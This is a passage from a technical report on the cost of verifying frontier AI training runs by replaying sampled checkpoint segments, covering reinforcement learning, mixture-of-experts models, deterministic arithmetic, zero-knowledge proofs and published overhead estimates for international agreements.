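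That level of isolation would protect the weights but not the developer's methods. At one kilobit a second, copying the reference run's weights would take about 200 years, but copying a 10-kilobyte description of a new training technique would take 80 seconds. Cankaya notes that even a few bits leaked from the replay clusters could matter, because they contain programmable machines that the inspector controls. The clusters need stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, although they are much smaller.

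Much of the recent discussion of replay servers concerns inference rather than training. In one example, from a debate about data centres that are allowed to run models but not train them, the server has 1% of the data centre's compute. Each replay takes ten times as much compute as the original computation because the server has to run software written for different chips. The server can still check one computation in 1,000, so the developer could expect to run only about 1,000 forbidden computations before being caught.

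The same server would be much less effective for training. Inference consists of many small computations that all start from the same weights. In the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, one hash can cover just a few words of output, so each check requires little recomputation. In the reference training run, a server with 1% of the compute and a tenfold penalty could replay only 1,000 steps in 81 days, or five segments of 200 steps. Replaying five sampled segments would have a 41% chance of catching a developer that fabricated 10% of the run, and a 0.5% chance of catching one that fabricated 1,000 consecutive steps. Replaying all 29 segments during the run would require 5.8% of the compute, or about 950 chips.

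## Runs with reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models

The reference run trains a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, on text that existed before the run began. Many frontier developers build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, and then train them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude both from their estimate that verification would add about 2 to 10% to the developer's costs. They expect they can extend their scheme to cover both, but don't estimate what that would cost.

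### Text the model writes during training

In a typical reinforcement learning step, the model writes several answers to each of many problems. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer can commit to the problems and the scoring rules in advance, but not to the batches, because these include answers that depend on weights that don't exist yet. The developer has to commit to each batch after generating it, then either store the text or regenerate it when the inspector asks.

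If the reference model writes 4,096 answers averaging 3,800 tokens, the text comes to 15.6 million tokens, or 62 megabytes, as much as one step of the reference run reads. Storing it costs about 4 cents a year at the higher storage price. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so regenerating the text would cost at least $33. The real cost is probably several times higher, because a model generates each answer one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. At a quarter of the efficiency of training, regenerating the text would cost about $130. Storing it for a year is therefore roughly 900 to 3,500 times cheaper.

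### Checking where the text came from

A replay that starts from the stored text confirms only that training on this text produced the recorded weights. If the developer secretly took the answers from a stronger model or added forbidden documents, every weight update would still match. Published tests of replay on fine-tuning don't address this. Su and colleagues treat the batch schedule and random seeds as fixed inputs, and Xia and colleagues replay from the states and batches that the developer supplies.

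To check where an answer came from, the inspector needs the weights that produced it, the prompt and the random seed. LMSYS's announcement *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a suitable sampling method for SGLang, the group's text-generation program. SGLang uses the seed to calculate a random number for each possible next token, adds it to the model's score for that token and picks the token with the highest total. The same prompt and seed then always give the same answer, and answers still vary between seeds.

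The inspector can run the finished answer through the model in a single pass instead of generating it again one token at a time. The pass gives the model's scores at every position, and the seed then determines which token the program should have picked at each one. This works only if the single pass gives the same scores as the original generation, bit for bit. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detent* on three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When they regenerated 512 answers in different batches, all of them came out the same, and the probabilities matched exactly when they ran the finished text back through the model.

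If the developer trains on text generated by the current weights, this check adds almost no compute, because the replayed training step computes the same scores anyway. But developers often keep the chips busy by generating text with weights that are a few updates old. The inspector then needs those older weights and a separate pass over the text, which adds about a third to the compute for replay.

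A developer that chooses its own seeds could generate many answers and keep the ones it wants. The inspector should therefore supply the seeds, or the developer should commit beforehand to a rule for choosing them. If the training method discards some answers, the record has to include those too.

### Replaying tools and environments

The inspector must also check the score, since the developer could steer the model by falsifying it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program decides whether an answer is right. If a trained model does the scoring, the inspector needs its weights and a record of how the developer trained it. For tasks that are hard to check with a program, DeepSeek uses the model in training as its own judge, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the inspector must verify the generated judgments too. In the final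 stage, DeepSeek trains the model to match more than ten specialist models on text the model generates, so an inspector replaying that stage would also need the specialists' weights.

Models also increasingly use tools during training, for example to run code or search the web. To rerun code, the inspector needs a copy of the software environment and its random seeds. The record must also list which programs timed out, because a test that fails after ten seconds on one machine might pass on a faster one. If the tests for each of the 4,096 answers take ten processor-minutes, rerunning them all takes about 680 processor-hours, though the inspector could rerun only a sample.

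A replay can't reproduce the results of an old web search or a conversation with a person, so the developer has to store the responses and the inspector feeds them into the replay. At 1 megabyte per answer, the stored responses take up about 4 gigabytes per step, or 41 terabytes for 10,000 steps, which is only about the size of seven checkpoints of the reference run.

A developer could cheat by forging a recorded response, such as a search result that contains a stronger model's solution. If the model in training copied the solution, every token it wrote would still pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that hashes all traffic entering the cluster. It could confirm that the response came from outside, but not that the website was genuine.

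*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a system that logs every action and update in a hash chain and can regenerate each recorded interaction from its seed. The log and replay show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but even a perfect replay of the environment doesn't show that the claimed training procedure produced that record. An early version also hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical training runs got different hashes, and an inspector comparing the hashes would have wrongly accused an honest developer.

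### What deterministic generation costs

Generation is harder to repeat exactly than ordinary training because the batch size changes as requests start and finish, and the software adapts its arithmetic to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of adding four numbers. With one request, two processors might share the work and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With more requests, each processor handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, so the result can round differently.

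Batch-invariant arithmetic gives a request the same result regardless of which other requests share its batch, so the inspector can check any answer without rerunning the others. The developer could instead log every batch, but the inspector would have to recreate all the batches an answer was part of to check it.

Early versions of batch-invariant arithmetic were slow. LMSYS reports that generation took 34% longer on average on a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 61.5% longer for Thinking Machines' earlier implementation. These slowdowns reduce throughput by about 26% and 38%. On much larger mixture-of-experts models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant arithmetic reduced throughput by up to 74%. They recovered much of the speed by padding every batch to the same size, so that the ordinary fast routines always add numbers in the same order. In one test, a single generation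 pass took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant arithmetic and 32.6 with padding.

The latest figures, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, show a smaller slowdown. Their system generated text for reinforcement learning at 84 to 92% of the standard speed. They noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that the differences arise when the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system finds the few values that determine which routine runs and fixes them in advance.

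The table applies these figures to a 100-million-dollar reinforcement learning run that spends half its budget on generation.

| Method | Extra generation time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, early version | 61.5% | $31 million |
| LMSYS, average | 34% | $17 million |
| Batch-invariant arithmetic on large models, worst case in Zhao and colleagues' tests | 285% | $142 million |
| Xin and colleagues | 9–19% | $4.5–9.7 million |

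Even the lowest figure is several times the cost of replaying 29 segments of the reference run.

It is also unclear how reliable the existing deterministic modes are. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used generation program, after changes such as dividing prompts differently or reusing earlier results. Both modes passed Xin and colleagues' main tests, but SGLang's seeded answers changed when another request in the batch used a different sampling method. An inspector would therefore have to test the developer's exact software and settings. Xin and colleagues' guarantee for their system holds only for one model and one deployment, and they have not yet applied the system to reinforcement learning with tools.

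### Why developers may want matching arithmetic anyway

In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate text with one program and train the model on it with another. Even with the same weights, the two programs can give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The updates are calculated as if the text came from the model being trained, so the mismatch distorts them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* says that reinforcement learning amplifies even tiny differences.

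One cause is that the two programs often divide the model among different numbers of chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes a method that adds partial results in fixed pairs, so the order is the same however many chips share the work. Gensyn's TreeFold does much the same with gradients. In tests, an 8-billion-parameter model answered each problem under 12 combinations of batch size and chip count. Ordinary arithmetic gave 12 different answers per problem, batch-invariant arithmetic gave about eight, and the fixed pairs gave one. An inspector could therefore use fewer chips than the developer did.

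Generation took 22 to 63% longer, but the model learned better. After training on school mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 73% of them on the first try, compared with 60% after ordinary training. Xin and colleagues saw a larger effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the ordinary run, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500, while the run with matching arithmetic stayed stable and reached a reward of 0.84. The run with matching arithmetic took 18% longer per token.

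These are small models, and Xin and colleagues deliberately chose a training recipe known to collapse. Developers can also reduce the problem with less overhead, for example by using a more precise number format or giving less weight to tokens whose probabilities disagree. But a developer that adopts matching arithmetic to improve its model already has most of what an inspector needs.

### Checkpoints in mixture-of-experts models

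In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of sub-networks called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. A checkpoint has to include all the experts, so the total number of parameters determines its size. The compute for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, which are the ones that token uses.

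Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active. At 14 bytes per parameter, its training state is 14 terabytes, 2.5 times as large as the reference run's. With the same batch size and equally efficient chips, a step costs $7.90, compared with $100 for the reference run. Relative to the cost of a step, a checkpoint is therefore about 31 times as large as in the reference run, which is the ratio of Kimi K2's total to active parameters. DeepSeek's largest V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, has a ratio of 33.

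The table compares the reference run with two runs of a model like Kimi K2. It uses the formula for the cheapest segment length, with storage at $20 a terabyte, 29 draws and *R* = 1.

| | Reference run | Kimi K2, same number of tokens | Kimi K2, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $100 million | $7.9 million | $100 million |
| Steps | 1 million | 1 million | 12.7 million |
| Cheapest segment length | 198 steps | 1,105 steps | 3,933 steps |
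| Storage and replay | $1.15 million | $0.51 million | $1.8 million |
| Share of the run's cost | 1.15% | 6.4% | 1.8% |

If the developer kept 200-step segments in the cheaper Kimi K2 run, storage would cost $1.4 million, or 18% of the run, while replay would cost $46,000. A developer that spends as much on a mixture-of-experts model as on a dense one faces a much smaller increase, because it trains for far more steps. DeepSeek trains most of its weights with the Muon optimizer, which keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. That would reduce the 14 terabytes to about 10.

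The inspector's cluster needs more memory but can be slower. The 14-terabyte state doesn't fit in the 10.24 terabytes of memory on a 128-chip cluster, so the inspector has to keep the master weights and optimizer values in the host machines. A step then takes about 71 seconds of computation, plus up to 8 seconds to move those values to the chips and back. Loading a checkpoint over a 10-gigabit link takes 3.1 hours, almost as long as replaying 200 steps, which is another reason to use longer segments.

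### How routing magnifies rounding differences

In a dense model, a tiny rounding difference usually causes only a tiny change in the next layer, but in a mixture-of-experts model the router can turn it into a large one. Suppose the router scores two experts 0.5001 and 0.5000, and only the higher-scoring one gets the last slot for a token. A difference of 0.0002 in one score can reverse their order and send the token through a different set of weights. The changed output can then alter the routing in later layers. Zhang and colleagues say that this makes the mismatch between generation and training much worse in mixture-of-experts models.

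An inspector who relies on a tolerance would have to loosen it to allow for such switches. Alternatively, the inspector could make the replay use the experts recorded from the router's original choices, after checking that their scores were close to the highest. For a model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers and eight experts per token, recording these choices would take about 15 gigabytes a step, or 15 petabytes over a million steps, which is slightly more than the checkpoints take at the cheapest spacing.

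Deterministic training avoids most of this storage and appears feasible for these models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the exchange of tokens between chips was repeatable at every size they tested. They add that the developer needs a fixed rule for ties between experts, such as choosing the lower-numbered one. DeepSeek had to fix another source of variation in the backward pass, where several chips wrote to the same buffer in no fixed order. Its software now sorts the tokens beforehand and gives each chip a separate buffer.

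DeepSeek's training also has an unusual feature that would complicate replay. When the loss suddenly jumps, the software rolls training back a short way and temporarily chooses experts using weights from an earlier step. It computes and stores these choices in advance. A checkpoint from such a period would have to include the stored choices, or the older weights needed to recompute them, because the current weights could send tokens to different experts.

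## A complete budget for a frontier-scale run, set against published estimates

Checking the reference run by replaying 29 segments of 200 steps each would cost about 6% as much as the run. The figure is 3% under favourable assumptions and 20% under unfavourable ones. Deterministic training is the largest expense in all three cases.

In every case, the developer saves its training state every 200 steps, the inspector draws the segments on the day training ends, and the developer then deletes the checkpoints that no drawn segment needs. The inspection has a 95% chance of catching a developer that fabricated 10% of the segments. The run costs $100 million, so each amount in the table, given in millions of dollars, is also a percentage of the run's cost.

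| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.60 | 3.00 | 8.20 |
| Hashing, and pauses to save | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Storage until the draw | 0.31 | 0.57 | 1.94 |
| Re-execution | 0.58 | 1.16 | 5.80 |
| Total of these four | 2.59 | 4.83 | 16.04 |
| Idle inspector hardware | 0 | 1.01 | 3.53 |
| Total | 2.59 | 5.84 | 19.57 |
| Added cost if the developer already trains deterministically and saves checkpoints | 0.96 | 2.81 | 11.34 |

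The low and high figures for deterministic training are the slowdowns that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with short and long sequences, respectively. The middle figure adjusts the long-sequence result for a 405-billion-parameter model. Storage costs $100 per terabyte per year in the low case and $617 in the high case. The middle case uses the earlier assumption of $20 per terabyte for the whole period. The replay penalty, *R*, is 1 in the low case, 2 in the middle case and 10 in the high case. A penalty of 2 would cover replaying every segment twice, which helps to expose faulty chips.

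The total could exceed the high case, because deterministic training would cost up to $10 million more if the pessimistic estimate for sums across chips is right. But the budget lines are unlikely to all reach their high values in the same run.

### Counting the inspector's chips once

The re-execution line counts the inspector's chip-hours at the developer's rate of $3.14, which already includes a share of the hardware's purchase price. Adding the cluster's full price would count the hardware cost of the busy hours twice, so the hardware line covers only the hours when the cluster has nothing to inspect. The rate for those hours is $1.34 per chip-hour, which is Cankaya's price of $12 million for 256 chips spread over four years.

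In the low case, the inspector rents the chips or shares a cluster that is always in use, so it pays for no idle time. In the middle case, the inspector owns 128 chips and checks one such run a year. Replay takes four months, and the cluster is idle for the other eight. With a tenfold penalty, the same cluster would need 20 months, so in the high case the inspector has 512 chips, which finish in five months.

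The table leaves out guards, secure rooms and shielding. It also assumes that both sides accept a single cluster. If they need three clusters of 128 chips that check one another, and each replays every segment once at *R* = 1, the middle total rises from 5.8% to about 9%, with most of the increase due to idle chips.

### The added cost

For a developer that already trains deterministically and saves checkpoints, the inspection adds about 1% to the cost in the low case, 3% in the middle case and 11% in the high case. Storage still counts as an added cost because fault recovery requires only the latest checkpoints.

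The inspector pays most of the added cost. In the middle case, the developer pays $3.7 million of the $5.8 million gross cost, but only about $0.6 million of the $2.8 million added cost. A government that wants developers to accept inspection could therefore gain a lot by first encouraging deterministic training for its own benefits.

### Disputes

None of the cases includes the cost of investigating mismatches, which could be considerable even if the developer is honest. At Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' rate of silent hardware errors, the original training of the 29 segments would include 2 to 18 errors. If the errors fall at random and each one changes the weights, 2 to 14 of the 29 segments would fail to match.

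Rerunning a segment twice with a detailed debugging tool costs up to $80,000, so the computation for these disputes would cost between $0.1 million and $1.1 million. Interpreting the results may be harder than paying for the reruns. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise deliberate changes as hardware errors, and they list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

### Which inputs matter most

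The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time. It leaves out idle hardware, so the starting total is 4.8%. The last column shows the total if the developer knows about the change in advance and picks the segment length that minimizes the total.

| Change | Total with 200-step segments | Total with the cheapest segment length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Storage costs $685 per terabyte instead of $20 | 23.7% | 12.6% |
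| The inspector draws 299 segments instead of 29 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| The run has 100,000 steps instead of 1,000,000 | 15.3% | 8.2% |
| The model has 7 billion parameters instead of 405 billion | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| The replay penalty is 10 instead of 2 | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Storage has the largest effect because its cost range is so wide. The higher figure is what a developer would pay to keep the whole record for another year at $617 per terabyte. The parties can avoid most of that cost by drawing the segments promptly, so it depends largely on the terms of the agreement. They have less control over the replay penalty, which depends on which chips the inspector can obtain and trust.

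The ranking partly reflects the size of the changes. Replay takes *R* × *k* × *L* steps, so multiplying the sample size by ten has the same effect as multiplying the replay penalty by ten. Sample size ranks higher here because it increases tenfold, to 299 draws (enough to catch a developer that fabricated 1% of the segments), while the penalty increases fivefold. Either change also means the inspector needs more chips or more time.

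Replay costs a larger share of a shorter run, because the sample stays the same size. With the same batch size, a run of 100,000 steps costs $10 million, and replaying 5,800 of those steps at *R* = 2 costs $1.16 million, or 11.6%. The storage share doesn't change, because the developer keeps a tenth as many checkpoints for a run that costs a tenth as much.

Model size hardly affects the shares for storage and replay, because checkpoint size and the cost of a step grow together. The smaller model has a higher total because attention takes up more of its computation, so deterministic training slows it by 8.2% instead of about 3%.

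Choosing a better segment length reduces the effect of most of these changes. If either storage or replay becomes ten times more expensive, their combined cost at the cheapest segment length rises only about threefold. But the developer can find that length only if it knows, before training starts, how many segments the inspector will draw and how long it must keep the files. Changing the segment length does not reduce the 3% for deterministic training.

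### The estimate of 2 to 10%

The published estimate that comes closest to a full budget is the one by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million. They put the developer's overhead at about $2 to $10 million, or 2 to 10%:

- deterministic training, $1.6 to $8.2 million
- hashing six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, $0.5 to $1.5 million
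- storing the weights from the latest 100 steps, less than $0.1 million.

Only the first figure is a measurement. The hashing figure is a target for a program that has not yet been optimized, and the storage figure is a calculation. The total leaves out the possible slowdown from sums across chips and applies only to pre-training dense models.

The total also excludes the proof system, which takes the place of replay in their design. In a separate summary, they estimate that proving a sample of the computation would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget. Adding that barely changes the range, but their worst case of 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen challenges would cost $7 to $14 million and bring the overall range to roughly 9 to 24%.

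The estimate looks similar to the budget above, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same measurements of deterministic training. The rest of the estimate covers hashes of intermediate values and 100 copies of the weights, while the rest of the budget covers an archive of full training states.

### Systems that people have built and timed

Several research groups have measured more complete systems on much smaller models. Their overheads are mostly higher, and they count different things.

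| Source | Overhead | What it counts | How far it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 14% | Commitments, and replay by five inspectors | Projected to a million steps from tests on 25 million weights |
| Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% | Hashing, sketches of the weights and replay of about 1% of steps, all on the developer's chips | Measured on a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150–230% | The inspector's whole procedure, including a comparison model, but not the developer's costs | Measured on models with up to 500,000 parameters |
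| Donaghy and colleagues | 570% | Arithmetic that matches on different chips, and hashing at every step, but not storage or audits | Measured on a 1.6-billion-parameter model, using 48 chips |

The 14% figure is too low to cover all the computation, because five inspectors who each replay 5% of the steps redo 25% of the run between them. It presumably measures elapsed time, with the five working in parallel. That is useful for estimating how long a result will take, but the cost of the chips depends on the full 25%.

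The 570% overhead comes mostly from making arithmetic give the same results on almost any device, so it is a poor estimate of the overhead of deterministic training on matching hardware.

None of these percentages carries over directly to the reference run, because the models were so much smaller.

### What the treaty literature says about cost

Reports on international agreements often recommend re-execution but say much less about its cost. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to rerunning parts of a declared workload. It covers ways to fake a record, possible defences and the problem of inexact results, but does not estimate the cost of the replay.

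The published estimates include two related figures that are easy to misapply. The first is that storing the data for later checks would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of inference. That estimate covers the text users send to a finished model, which takes up very little space. Training checkpoints are far larger, and storing them costs 0.57% of the reference run even in the middle case.

The other figure comes from an expert they interviewed, who said that emulating an AI chip on different hardware takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computation. At that ratio, replaying the 29 segments would cost $5.8 billion, 58 times the cost of the run. The expert considered emulation practical only at very small scales, such as checking a few operations on a chip that the inspector suspects has been tampered with.

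In the executive summary of their report, Scher and Thiergart describe partial rerunning as one way to account for a data centre's chip-hours, but they give no cost there for the replay or for the trusted facility it would need.

*How to Catch a GPU*, a more recent survey by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), sorts the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Three of the eight include rerunning declared workloads. The survey's discussion of that measure gives no cost either, because it aims to assess technical feasibility. It does note that enforcement becomes more expensive as the computation needed for a violation falls, because more actors can then break the agreement. A budget for one run is little help in estimating that expense. If inspectors had to check 50 runs like the reference run each year, the middle case would cost about $290 million a year, or somewhat less if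 the inspections shared hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. Most of the cost is in producing the proof, since an inspector can check it in milliseconds on a laptop.

The often-quoted overhead of 500,000 times for such proofs comes from a footnote by Baker and colleagues, who call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate. They took a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on a single chip. Ordinary software on the same kind of chip generated 668 tokens a second, or about 540,000 tokens in 803 seconds.

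This is an estimate for inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as the overhead for training. The estimate also assumes that each proof covers a single token. A model can process many tokens in one pass, so the overhead per token would be lower if the proof covered a longer text.

If training had the same overhead, proving one $100 step of the reference run would cost $50 million. Proving all 5,800 sampled steps would cost $290 billion, while an inspector with suitable chips could replay them for $580,000.

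Another drawback of conventional proof systems is that they work with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer first has to convert the model to a format without floating-point rounding. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This may be acceptable for inference, but an inspector of a training run wants to know whether the recorded weights came from the declared steps.

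The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proves statements about the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. To keep the cost down, it checks only a sample of each matrix multiplication:

1. During training, the developer commits to the intermediate values.
2. The inspector later picks a step, an operation and some random entries of its result.
3. The developer reruns the operation and supplies the numbers that went into those entries.
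4. The proof shows that the numbers match the commitments and that the arithmetic on them is correct.

Checking 4,605 random entries leaves a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the price of four kinds of challenge, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and suggest a mix for a run of 100,000 steps.

| What the developer proves | Cost of each proof | Number | Total |
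|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A whole step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is the $326,000 mentioned earlier. An inspector who only wants to know whether the developer exceeded a compute limit could spend perhaps $15,000 to $25,000. For example, if the developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half of its steps would use undeclared text. Seven random checks of the input data would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step.

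These costs are low because the inspector asks for so few proofs, but each proof takes a great deal of computation. Proving a whole step with a batch of 2,048 tokens takes an estimated 7,200 chip-hours. The reference run's chips process that many tokens in about 15 chip-seconds, so the proof takes about 1.7 million times as much chip time.

The batch size also affects the cost of checking gradients, because a weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. A step of the reference run has 15.6 million tokens. On the same assumptions, checking the sampled gradients over all of them would take roughly 220 times as much work as the estimate allows, raising the cost of proving one step to about $3 million. The developer could avoid much of this by committing to partial gradients and proving a random selection of them, but that would require more hashing during training and give a weaker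 check of each step.

The prices are also untested. They are based on a chip proving a million elementary constraints a second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic, and on each multiplication and addition taking about 90 constraints, though the real number could be from 50 to 150. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest part of their plan and say the protocol would need redesigning if it failed. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

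If the approach works, its main advantage will be that rivals no longer have to agree on a replay cluster. The developer would still have to train deterministically, which is the largest cost in the budget.

### A checklist for overhead figures

- **What is the percentage a share of?** A cost that is 5% of one training run may be less than 1% of the developer's spending on research compute.
- **How small a falsehood would the inspection catch, and how often?** Anyone can make replay look cheap by drawing fewer segments.
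- **Does the figure include the slowdown of every training step?** Some estimates count only the steps that the inspector replays.
- **Which files does the developer store, and for how long?** Check whether the estimate covers full training states or just the weights, and the whole run or just its latest steps.
- **What chips does the inspector have?** An estimate that assumes the developer's own kind of chip may be ten times too low for an inspector who can't obtain it.
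- **Does the estimate charge for both chip-hours and the purchase of the same chips?** It should add only the cost of idle time.
- **Is it a measure of computation or of elapsed time?** Ten inspectors working in parallel finish sooner but don't use less computation.
- **What did someone actually measure?** Look for the size of the model, the sequence length and the number of chips, and for any step from a small test to a frontier run.
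- **Is the cost gross or added?** The added cost may be much lower for a developer that already trains deterministically.
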